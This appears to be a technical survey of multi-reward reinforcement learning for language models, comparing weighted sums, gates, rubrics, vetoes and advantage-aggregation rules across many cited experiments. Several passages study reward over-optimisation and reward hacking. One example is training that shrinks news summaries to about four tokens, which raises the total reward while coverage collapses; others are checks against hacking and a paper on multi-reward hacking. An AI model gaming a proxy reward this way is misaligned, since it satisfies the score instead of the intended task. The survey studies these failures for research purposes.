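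Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. They judged quality by averaging other automatic measures of wording and diversity instead of using human ratings.

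When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on either of two rewards alone, without a KL penalty, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward level at the peak a proxy point. They then modelled quality as a function of both rewards together and found that the best pair of levels differed from the two separate peaks. They attribute the shift to correlation between the rewards. This is plausible, because training on one reward can also raise the other, but they tested only one pair of rewards and did not vary the correlation.

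In a weighted sum, each extra point counts the same, even beyond the level where the reward stops being useful. Moskovitz and colleagues trained the model to bring each average reward to that level, called its proxy point, while staying close to the starting model, and adjusted the weights during training. This produced better text than a weighted sum tuned over ten runs, and the results held up better when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did targets taken from the two separate peaks. Finding good targets requires some access to the true measure of quality, which for most tasks means human ratings.

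METEOR and the intent score have fixed scales, so a numerical target has a clear meaning. With learned reward models, a developer has to find a new target for each model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a test of such a target, using the most conservative one from several training runs. The test used only one reward model, so it does not show how correlated learned rewards behave.

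### Ratings for separate attributes

A reward model can also learn from numerical ratings. A multi-attribute reward model predicts separate ratings for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, and training penalises the squared error of each prediction. Adding a constant to an accurate prediction would increase the error, so these scores have the same zero point as the rating scale. However, good ratings are harder to collect than comparisons, and models trained on ratings are often weaker.

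Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested whether it helps to add the scores of a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons and a multi-attribute model trained on human ratings. Reinforcement learning on the combined score steadily improved a 2-billion-parameter model, as judged by a larger reward model. But the combined score did worse than the Bradley–Terry score alone at picking the best of up to 405 responses, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the weakness of the multi-attribute model.

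One proposed solution is to train a single network with two outputs, one for comparisons and one for attribute ratings. Joint training improved both outputs on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses first.

| Output | Base model | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute ratings | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 66.0% | 79.9% |
| Comparisons | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 64.2% | 71.0% |

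Both rows use 40,000 comparisons and a set of about 20,000 rated responses. In reinforcement learning, the jointly trained comparison output worked about as well on its own as the average of both outputs. Most of the gain therefore came from training the shared network on the ratings, and little came from adding the scores. Another reward model judged the results, so human judges may find a smaller improvement.

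With many attributes, the designer also has to choose many weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set them from the entropy of each attribute's ratings, a measure of how evenly the ratings spread over the possible values:

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z), with weights proportional to e^(−H/2)

where p(z) is the share of responses with rating z. A rule with an entropy of 1 gets about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2.

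Li and colleagues had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. Rules whose ratings had higher entropy were less accurate at identifying the response that people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.84 to −0.96 across datasets, and the extended version of the paper also reports a correlation of −0.89 for 20 rules.

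They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict the ratings. On RewardBench's safety tasks, accuracy was 88.5% with entropy weights, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights chosen by a small neural network. Almost all the gain over equal weights came from one group of questions that a model should refuse, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different base model, overall accuracy rose from 77.7% to 83.1%, and the largest gain came from requests that a model should answer.

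Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that high-entropy rules deserve little weight, but their proof assumes that the ratings of such a rule are unrelated to quality, which need not be true. A rule whose ten ratings occurred equally often would have the highest possible entropy even if those ratings ranked every response correctly. *RAR^2* (2026) more usefully distinguishes stable differences among responses from noise in the judge's ratings of the same response. ENCORE is still a weighted sum, and Li and colleagues did not use it to train a policy, so its gains concern only the ranking of existing responses.

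### Rubrics that pay for each item

A rubric divides quality into still smaller parts, called criteria, and gives each a weight. The reward is usually the total weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the total positive weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses weights even for "essential" criteria, which it defines as those a response must meet to be valid. If one essential criterion has weight 5 and six optional ones have weight 1 each, a response that meets all the optional criteria but not the essential one scores 6/11, higher than the 5/11 for a response that meets only the essential one.

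*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares ways of combining the same medical criteria in a controlled experiment. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. A language model then graded the answers for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score measured how well they met detailed checklists similar to those used in training. The appropriateness score measured how well they met criteria that physicians had written and that training had not used, such as whether the answer stated an emergency referral clearly.

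| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the original checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
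| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

The weighted sum improved coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Length alone did not explain the decline, because a version with answers 42% shorter reached an appropriateness of only 27.1. A KL penalty with β = 0.04 restored appropriateness, but only by keeping the model close to its starting point.

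The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see what each reward encouraged. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the original criteria removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the most important advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points.

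Grouping makes the value of meeting one criterion depend on the others. If a group has three criteria and the model meets the first two with independent probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, going from never meeting the third to always meeting it raises the expected reward by only 0.18 of the group's weight. In a weighted sum, the same improvement always adds the third criterion's full weight.

The experiment is good evidence against rewarding every criterion separately, but it does not show that a strict gate is necessary. Partial credit for each group and a single overall score both worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. In these versions the judge considered several criteria together, which may matter as much as the formula. The researchers tried only one alternative set of weights, so another set might have done better. No combination rule brought appropriateness back to the untrained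 model's level, whereas training the model to imitate example answers raised it to 66.3.

The weighted sum reduced appropriateness by 11.2 points on science questions but raised it by 16.0 points on writing tasks. Regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the points lost on science questions.

### Vetoes and saturated criteria

A veto sets the whole reward to zero when a response breaks an important rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a veto if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric reward by the results of yes-or-no checks for reward hacking, so failing any check gives a reward of zero.

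A yes-or-no verdict has a fixed meaning, so these gates avoid the problem that Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. But they are sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a response has to pass ten checks, each check wrongly rejects 3% of good responses, and the errors are independent, 26% of good responses would receive a reward of zero.

ProRubric's failure clauses are a milder veto, because each one cancels the credit for only one group of criteria. Removing them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, which could be noise given the variation between runs. Putting all the criteria into one group left appropriateness about the same but reduced coverage to 33.5. With this single group, about two-thirds of the sets of responses sampled during training had the same reward for every response, so they gave GRPO no training signal.

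*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a more selective rule. It represents dependencies among the criteria as a graph and adjusts the credit for each criterion according to the criteria it depends on. This could prevent a response from earning points for explaining a diagnosis it got wrong, without cancelling credit for unrelated parts of the answer.

Other methods keep the sum but change what each criterion contributes. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that equal weights can have unequal effects, because the gap between a judge's scores for met and unmet criteria differs from one criterion to another. Using the judge's probability that a criterion is met does not solve this well, because confident judgments end up so close to 0 or 1 that they are hard to tell apart. The paper instead proposes limiting each score's range before adding it to the others.

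*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model from educational testing to estimate how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. In the standard two-parameter version of this model, the quality estimate depends on the verdicts on the criteria only through their weighted sum, and criteria that separate responses better get more weight. The method therefore changes how the weights are chosen but still lets a response make up for failing one criterion by meeting others.

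Better weights have brought modest gains in the available comparisons. *RUBAS* (2026) trained AI agents to act safely and compared fixed weights with weights that a judge chose for each task. Across three models, fixed weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness differed by at most one point. *Focal Reward* (2026) shifts weight away from criteria that the model's best responses already meet. Freezing the weights lowered the average benchmark score from 48.6 to 46.0.

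## Experiments that compare smaller weights with gates

When training a model to be brief makes it less accurate, the designer can lower the weight on the brevity reward or gate it, so that only correct answers earn it. In the most direct comparison, a gate under GRPO gave the same accuracy on hard problems as cutting the weight to a quarter, but produced six times as many over-long answers. Combining a gate with separate normalisation gave higher accuracy than any smaller weight tested, but also more over-long answers.

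### Lowering the weight on brevity

Liu and colleagues ran this comparison by training DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They used both GRPO and their own method, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. A correct answer received a reward of 1. A response of up to 4,000 tokens received a length reward of 1, multiplied by a weight between 0.25 and 1. In the gated version, only correct answers could receive the length reward.

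The conflict between the two rewards is clearest on AIME, a set of 30 difficult competition questions. Before this training, the model answered 55.4% of them correctly, and 85.6% of its responses exceeded 4,000 tokens. Each cell below gives the accuracy after training, followed by the share of over-long responses.

| Weight on length | GRPO, no gate | GDPO, no gate | GRPO, gate | GDPO, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
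| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Without a gate, lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and at least 95% of responses still stayed within the limit. Accuracy under GRPO rose a little with each reduction in the weight, but these differences are small compared with the noise. The model answered each question 16 times, so sampling alone gives each accuracy figure a standard error of up to 2.3 points. Variation between training runs adds to this error, and Liu and colleagues report repeated runs only for tool calling.

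With equal weights and no gate, GRPO also reduced AIME accuracy in the other two models, from 29.8% to 23.1% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 63.7% to 54.6% in the 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell less with GDPO, to 29.4% and 56.9%.

### Why moderate changes in the weight do little

Models learn to give short answers much more easily than they learn mathematics. In the training curves for the smallest model, with equal weights, the length reward almost reached its maximum within about the first 100 of 500 steps, while correctness dropped. A smaller weight on length may slow this down, but the model still has hundreds of steps to learn to be brief.

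Suppose a model has a probability b of solving a problem briefly and a higher probability l of solving it at length. With weight w on brevity and no gate, the average reward is b + w for a brief answer and l for a long one. The long answer has a higher average reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than w. That is impossible at w = 1, and at w = 0.5 the long answer has to add more than 50 percentage points, which is possible on few problems.

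With a gate, a brief answer earns b(1 + w), so the long one is better if l is greater than b(1 + w). The table compares the two rules on a hard problem and a moderate one. Each cell names the better choice, followed by the average rewards for a brief and a long answer.

| Problem | Sum, weight 0.25 | Sum, weight 0.1 | Gate, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: 10% if brief, 30% if long | Brief (0.35, 0.30) | Long (0.20, 0.30) | Long (0.20, 0.30) |
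| Moderate: 60% if brief, 80% if long | Brief (0.85, 0.80) | Long (0.70, 0.80) | Brief (1.20, 0.80) |

Long reasoning adds 20 points on both problems, so these weighted sums treat the two alike. The gate allows long reasoning only on the hard problem, where it triples the chance of success. A gate can therefore divide effort between the problems in a way that a single weight cannot, at least if the model can choose its length separately for each.

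*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about weights in a simplified model of GRPO, in which the policy can pursue either a primary reward or an easier auxiliary one. The primary weight needs to be about 1.1 times the auxiliary weight if the policy succeeds at the primary task 90% of the time, and about 3.9 times if it succeeds 30% of the time. The required ratio is roughly one divided by the success rate, so an auxiliary weight that suits easy problems is too large for hard ones.

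As in the earlier example, GRPO also cancels the weight on prompts where every answer is wrong, so lowering it has no effect there.

### Whether the gate gave better control

At full weight, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. It also prevented most of the early drop in correctness. But the share of over-long responses rose from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO, so at least part of the accuracy gain came from relaxing the length limit.

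Under GRPO, a smaller weight worked better than the full-weight gate. An ungated weight of 0.25 matched the gate's 53.3% accuracy on AIME, with 4.9% of responses over the limit. Averaged over all five mathematics tests, the smaller weight reached 68.8% accuracy with 2.1% of responses over the limit, compared with 68.3% and 10.7% for the gate. Gated runs with lower weights were more accurate than any ungated GRPO run, but between 38% and 51% of their AIME responses were too long. Liu and colleagues tried no ungated weight below 0.25, so an ungated weight of 0.1 might have produced results similar to those of these gated runs.

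The case for the gate is stronger under GDPO. With the full weight, the gated run was 3 points more accurate on AIME than the best ungated run, but 12.3% of its responses were over the length limit, compared with 3.9% for the ungated run. A developer's choice between them would depend on how much long answers matter. The gated GDPO run dominates the gated GRPO run with the same weight, and the two differ only in how they normalise the rewards.

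Liu and colleagues also argue that the weight becomes a more reliable control once the gate is in place. The GRPO results fit this claim, since each reduction in the gated weight increased the share of long answers on AIME. But with GDPO, that share rose from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then barely changed.

### Correct answers that a gate discourages

A gate stops a wrong answer from earning anything for brevity, but it does not guarantee that training encourages every correct answer. Suppose a share p of the answers in a group is correct, and a share q of those correct answers is brief. A long correct answer earns 1, and the group's average reward is p(1 + wq). GRPO gives the long correct answer a negative advantage whenever

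p(1 + wq) > 1.

If the weight is 1 and half of the correct answers are brief, this happens once more than two-thirds of the answers are correct. With 16 answers per question, at least 11 must be correct, or at least 15 if the weight is 0.25.

In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) proves an equivalent condition and blames it for a failed training run. The 10-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer no longer than the group's median correct answer and 0.5 for a longer correct one. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 35.9% to 43.9% in the first 40 steps but fell to 34.3% by step 78, when many groups had passed the two-thirds threshold. Vollmer proposes raising any negative advantage for a correct answer to zero. Vollmer used this fix in later runs but did not repeat the failed run, so the diagnosis is plausible but untested.

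A negative advantage is not always harmful. The length reward is meant to discourage longer solutions when a model already solves a problem reliably. But because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, it may also learn to cut its reasoning short on problems that need it.

Gated penalties can lower accuracy on easy problems too. In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a linear length penalty, which they define as applying only to correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the average response shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. They say accuracy fell because wrong answers, which carry no length penalty, distort the baseline for correct ones. But GRPO subtracts the same baseline from every answer in a group, so the baseline cannot change how a long correct answer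 compares with a short one.

Peng and colleagues propose DDCA, which compares the length of each correct answer only with that of other correct answers and multiplies the length penalty by the share of answers that are correct. It cut the average GSM8K response to 1,211 tokens with 85.0% accuracy, about the same accuracy as training with no length reward. When every answer in the group is correct, DDCA also gives the longer ones a negative advantage, so the strength of the length penalty seems to matter more than the sign of the advantage.

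### Priority inversion

In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) describe the conflict between rewards in terms of advantages. Priority inversion occurs when the auxiliary advantage has the opposite sign to the primary one and is large enough to reverse it.

Suppose a model writes four answers: a short correct one, a long correct one and two short wrong ones. If we normalise each reward separately, the correctness advantage is +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones. The length advantage is −1.73 for the long answer and +0.58 for the other three. With equal weights, the long correct answer totals 1 − 1.73 = −0.73 and each wrong answer totals −1 + 0.58 = −0.42, so training discourages the long correct answer more strongly than either wrong one.

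A gate prevents wrong answers from outranking correct ones, but it discards any difference in length among the wrong answers. If all the answers are wrong, it provides no training signal. The method that Yuan and colleagues propose, PAPO (Primary Advantage Policy Optimization), is meant to keep that information without allowing an inversion. Where the primary advantage P and the auxiliary advantage A have the same sign, PAPO adds them as P + αA, with α as the weight. Where the signs differ, it uses

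P × (1 − tanh(α|A| / |P|)).

Tanh turns any positive number into one between 0 and 1, so the factor in brackets is always positive. A conflicting auxiliary advantage can shrink the primary one almost to zero but cannot reverse it. For small conflicts, tanh(x) is close to x, and the rule behaves much like an ordinary sum. PAPO then normalises the results within the group again.

The next table applies several rules to the four answers, with all weights equal to 1.

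| Rule | Brief correct | Long correct | Each brief wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Separate normalisation, then sum | +1.58 | −0.73 | −0.42 |
| Gate, GRPO | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| PAPO before the last normalisation | +1.58 | +0.06 | −0.48 |
| PAPO after the last normalisation | +1.67 | −0.13 | −0.77 |

PAPO ranks both correct answers above the wrong ones, but its last step makes the long correct answer's advantage slightly negative. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and prove only that the step preserves the ranking. In this example, the gate protects the long correct answer better.

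PAPO's protection also disappears when all the answers in a group are wrong. Each answer's primary advantage is then zero, so the formula applies the auxiliary advantage in full. Any update from such a group favours short wrong answers, which a gate would prevent.

### How strong the evidence for PAPO is

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The primary reward was for correctness, and the auxiliary reward was for staying within 8,000 tokens. The table gives averages over six tests. The main results use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives one answer per question. A second evaluation, in the appendix, uses five sampled answers per question.

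| Training | Accuracy, greedy | Within limit, greedy | Accuracy, sampled | Within limit, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| Weighted sum, GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% | 52.5% | 96.9% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% | 52.3% | 97.7% |
| PAPO | 59.9% | 87.6% | 60.0% | 89.9% |

With greedy decoding, PAPO did better than the other methods on both objectives. With sampled answers, it was still the most accurate but exceeded the length limit more often. The sampled results look like Nvidia's results with gates, which also had higher accuracy but more long answers.

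The comparison does not show whether PAPO is better than a gate. Yuan and colleagues call GDPO a "representative gating method", but according to their appendix they used only its separate normalisation, with equal weights and no gate. The weighted sum also had equal weights, so the experiment did not compare PAPO with a smaller weight either. It does provide an independent test of GDPO's normalisation, which did not improve on GRPO here.

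The size of PAPO's lead depends heavily on a few small tests. Two of the six tests have 30 questions each and a third has 40. Yuan and colleagues list 272 questions for a fourth, Minerva, but its greedy scores fit a set of 48. With greedy decoding, PAPO answered about 15 more questions correctly than the weighted sum across these four tests, which accounts for more than four-fifths of its 8.9-point lead. If every question in the six tests counts equally, the lead shrinks to about 5.4 points with greedy decoding and 2.3 points with sampling. Sampling reduces the noise from decoding but doesn't measure how much the results would vary if Yuan and colleagues retrained the models.

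A test with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate the baseline, provides better evidence for the tanh rule. Estimating separate baselines for the two rewards raised mathematics accuracy from 54.5% to 55.7%. Adding the tanh rule raised it to 61.1%, and length compliance improved at both steps. The test isolates the effect of the rule from that of the separate baselines, but it did not include a gated version.

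Yuan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on 2,700 tasks in which it could call external tools, with an auxiliary reward for making fewer calls. Under GRPO, PAPO's accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 87.7% for the weighted sum, and both averaged 0.33 calls per task. The gain is smaller than in mathematics but was measured on more questions.

### Other gated length rewards

Gates are common in work on shortening a model's reasoning, but most of this work does not compare a gated reward with the same reward without the gate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests a method that multiplies correctness by one minus a length penalty. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) sets the length reward to zero for wrong answers. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) scales the penalty for correct answers by the share of attempts that succeed and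 keeps a separate, fixed penalty for wrong ones.

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support. Their method, LASER, adds 0.5 to the reward when an answer is correct and within a target length. A version that adapts the target to the problem's difficulty raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy by 6.1 points while cutting its token use by 63%. They tested the approach on models with up to 32 billion parameters. One variant also encourages longer exploration after a wrong answer, the opposite of what PAPO does when every answer is wrong.

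Another gated method in the same study did worse. It compared each correct answer's length with the rest of its group, and the model began to write overly short answers. Training accuracy initially fell while the total reward rose. The form of the length reward therefore seems to matter as well as the gate.

An earlier study from the Nvidia team, *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), places more emphasis on the training algorithm. It used a strict gate that rewarded only responses that were correct and no longer than 4,000 tokens. At the start of training, all 16 responses to almost half of the prompts received zero reward, so the model learned nothing from those prompts. Normalising over the whole batch instead of each group, with no change to the reward, raised AIME accuracy by about 3 points at a similar length, which is about as much as the later gate added under GRPO.

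The full DLER recipe also allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens and skipped prompts on which every response earned the same reward. With this recipe, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.6% on AIME, slightly above its accuracy before training, and its average response on that test shrank from 13,241 tokens to 3,230. When the team tried other length rewards with the same recipe, each changed the balance between accuracy and length, but none improved one without worsening the other. This suggests that changing the reward formula alone won't help much. The same team developed GDPO and DLER, so neither study independently confirms the other.

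### Other objectives and larger models

The experiments most relevant to weights and gates used models with at most 8 billion parameters and mostly combined rewards for correctness and length. They can show that a moderate change in weight may fail and that a gate can change the result, but not which weight a larger model would need. That weight depends on how often the model already succeeds and how much it gains from longer reasoning.

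The auxiliary reward is not always the easier one to learn. *SAW* (2026) trained a model to call tools with equal weights on correctness and format, and the correctness reward levelled off first. In that case, gating format on correctness would hold back the reward that the model was slower to learn.

Length and mathematical correctness are also unusually easy to measure. When the primary score comes from a reward model, the designer has to choose a threshold on a continuous scale. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tried several thresholds in this setting. All of them made responses too short and led to lower task rewards than multiplying the two scores, which shortened responses while matching the task reward of ordinary GRPO.

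*What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise recommends a smooth gate, which multiplies the reward for good behaviour by a factor that grows with correctness. Partly correct answers then earn partial credit. This matters more than one of the paper's stated reasons, that the reward stays differentiable, because methods such as GRPO never differentiate the reward. The paper also warns that if the model rarely succeeds at the primary task, a gate can leave it with almost nothing to learn from.

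A hard gate can still be the better choice. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trained models to write reusable programs for solving optimisation problems, and rewarded the quality of a solution only if it satisfied all the constraints. The paper also replaced this gate with a graded penalty to test whether partial credit for slight violations would help. On one of the tasks, the results suggested that the hard gate had helped by teaching the model to find valid solutions first.

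## Experiments that compare many combination rules

In multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, a well-tuned weighted sum has performed as well as much more elaborate rules. In the largest comparison on language models, a sum with equal weights often lost accuracy, as did most of the alternatives, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of rule.

### Well-tuned sums in multi-task learning

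In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained networks to translate English into two languages at once. For the weighted sum, they tried nine splits of the training examples between the languages, which on average has the same effect as changing the weights. They trained with each split at six learning rates, for a total of 54 models. They then tested five methods that adjust the weights or updates during training.

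For French with Chinese and French with German, all five methods ended on the front traced by the weighted sums, and in most runs their weights barely changed. For French with Romanian, a weighted sum with a split of about 30 to 70 did best on both languages, while the other methods stayed near equal weights and did worse. Computing a separate update for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Using that time to train a larger model instead improved results on both languages.

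Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, kept the weights equal and instead tuned the regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. On three image datasets with up to 40 tasks, no specialised method clearly beat the equal-weight sum. Kurin and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning on 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks, whereas Xin and colleagues studied only supervised learning, in which the correct outputs are given. After they normalised the rewards and stabilised the training, the sum again did about as well as the alternatives. A 50-task run took about 15 hours with the sum and more than a week with three of the other methods.

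These results carry over only partly to language models. A network can translate well into both French and Chinese, but a single answer cannot be both long enough for careful reasoning and as short as possible. The training data also differs. A translation network trains on the same sentences whatever it has learned, but a language model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, so if it stops writing long ones, it can no longer learn from them.

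### Nine rules on language models

Lu and Jiang tested nine rules on language models, five that combine rewards and four that combine gradients. An objective's gradient is the parameter change that improves that objective fastest.

| Rule | How it combines the objectives |
|---|---|
| Linear | Adds the rewards with equal weights |
| Lagrangian | Maximises one reward and raises the weight of any other whose average is below its target |
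| Tchebycheff (smooth version) | Shifts weight towards objectives far below the best score seen so far |
| Dynamic | Adjusts the reward weights during training |
| PAMA | Uses a formula based on the smallest advantage |
| MGDA | Looks for an update that improves every objective |
| GradNorm | Balances the sizes of the gradients |
| Nash-MTL | Treats the choice of update as a bargain between objectives |
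| FAMO | Aims for similar rates of improvement |

MGDA chooses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If two gradients are at right angles and one is three times as long as the other, MGDA gives the long gradient a weight of 0.1 and the short one 0.9, and both objectives then improve at the same rate. MGDA therefore puts a large weight on objectives with small gradients, which can include those that have almost stopped improving.

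All of these rules except PAMA train on a weighted sum of rewards or gradients at each step. None of the rules gates one reward on another or multiplies the scores, so the study cannot show whether a gate or a product would have done better.

Lu and Jiang used six datasets and nine models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, but did not test every model on every dataset. The main comparison uses MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with 300 for training and 100 for testing. Each response received three scores of 0 or 1. Accuracy required the right answer, and clarity required a marked final answer and visible steps. Conciseness required the response to be shorter than the average of all responses so far in training, so the standard became stricter as the model's responses got shorter.

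### Accuracy lost to brevity

Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone and then on all three together to see what each one did. The results are averages over three runs.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Clarity | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
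| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

Training on accuracy alone made most responses clear and halved their length. Adding the other two rewards made responses much shorter still, but lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. Unstable training explains only part of this drop, because accuracy fell 5.9 points from its peak when it was the only reward and 14.1 points when there were three.

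With all three rewards, accuracy averaged 0.465 between steps 20 and 40, so stopping early would have prevented much of the decline, though responses would probably have been longer. Kurin and colleagues also found that early stopping was enough for a plain sum to match the specialised methods on one of their image datasets.

Lu and Jiang count a run as showing interference if one objective falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than the noise, while another improves. They ran the nine rules and their own method, COVER, once on each of three small models. Of these 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that declined. Eighteen of the 19 were on two Qwen2.5 models, the base model above and an instruction-tuned version. On the instruction-tuned model, accuracy started at 0.48 and ended between 0.38 and 0.46 under every rule except PAMA.

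On the third model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the linear rule caused interference. PAMA failed to learn, and the other seven rules and COVER improved all three objectives.

The gradient-based rules did little to prevent drops in accuracy on the Qwen2.5 models. The largest drop was with MGDA, where the base model's accuracy fell 0.42 from its peak. This may be partly because MGDA gives more weight to small gradients, and partly because the objectives' gradients rarely pointed in opposite directions, so there was little of the direct conflict that such methods are designed to resolve.

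### A summary of four tokens

The worst collapse came in news summarisation, where Lu and Jiang trained the instruction-tuned model with equal weights on coverage, faithfulness and, again, conciseness. Coverage measured how much of a reference summary the model's summary reproduced, and faithfulness measured how much of the model's summary matched the reference. The average summary shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

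Training did maximise the reward it was given. Faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794, and the total of the three scores rose from 1.40 to 1.79. But two of the three scores favoured very short summaries, because a summary of a few words can easily match the reference and is always concise. A larger weight on coverage from the start might have prevented this, as might a gate that rewarded conciseness only above some level of coverage, but Lu and Jiang tested neither.

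The same problem was milder in programming. As programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424.

### Raising the weight of a lagging objective

COVER is meant to correct the weights before an objective declines. It uses the covariance rule described earlier, which tracks how strongly each objective's score varies with the advantages. COVER raises an objective's weight while this covariance is below a target, and it never lowers any weight.

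On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a high target for accuracy raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, averaged over three runs. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859, and the average response grew from 116 tokens to 189. Accuracy gains also came with longer answers for the gates in the previous section.

The covariance never reached this target of 0.40, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, from 33% of the total to 74%. With targets of 0.15 or less, which were within the covariance's usual range, final accuracy was about the same as with equal weights. A fixed weight of 60% or 70% on accuracy might have worked as well as COVER, but Lu and Jiang did not try unequal fixed weights on this dataset.

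COVER also looks better in the single-run comparison of all ten methods than in repeated runs. In the single run, its accuracy on this model fell only 0.04 from its peak. In the repeated runs, it fell by an average of 0.10 to 0.17, depending on the target.

In programming, COVER raised the final pass rate from 0.424 to 0.475 but reduced conciseness somewhat. It failed in summarisation, where coverage lost almost half its value in the first ten steps, while its share of the total weight rose only from 33% to 35%. By the end, coverage had 68% of the weight but was still at 0.053.

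The moving standard for conciseness helps explain why the larger weight could not reverse the collapse. Once most summaries have about four tokens, a summary like the original ones no longer counts as concise. Under COVER's final weights, its reward would be about 0.45, compared with about 0.70 for a typical four-token summary. The model would also have to write longer summaries before training could reward them.

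### The same rule on different models

The difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 persisted in larger models. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 0.74 to 0.51 for Ministral-8B, while their responses shrank to about 100 tokens. Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 0.31 to 0.80 on MATH-500 and from 0.49 to 0.95 on a set of algebra problems. Its responses also became shorter but still averaged about 650 tokens.

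Lu and Jiang offer a mathematical explanation. They derive conditions under which training on a combined reward approaches the best policy, and these conditions depend on the model. Training can stall if the model gives the best response a low probability, or if the gradients from different tokens cancel out. Checking the conditions for a real language model would take too much computation, so the explanation remains untested.

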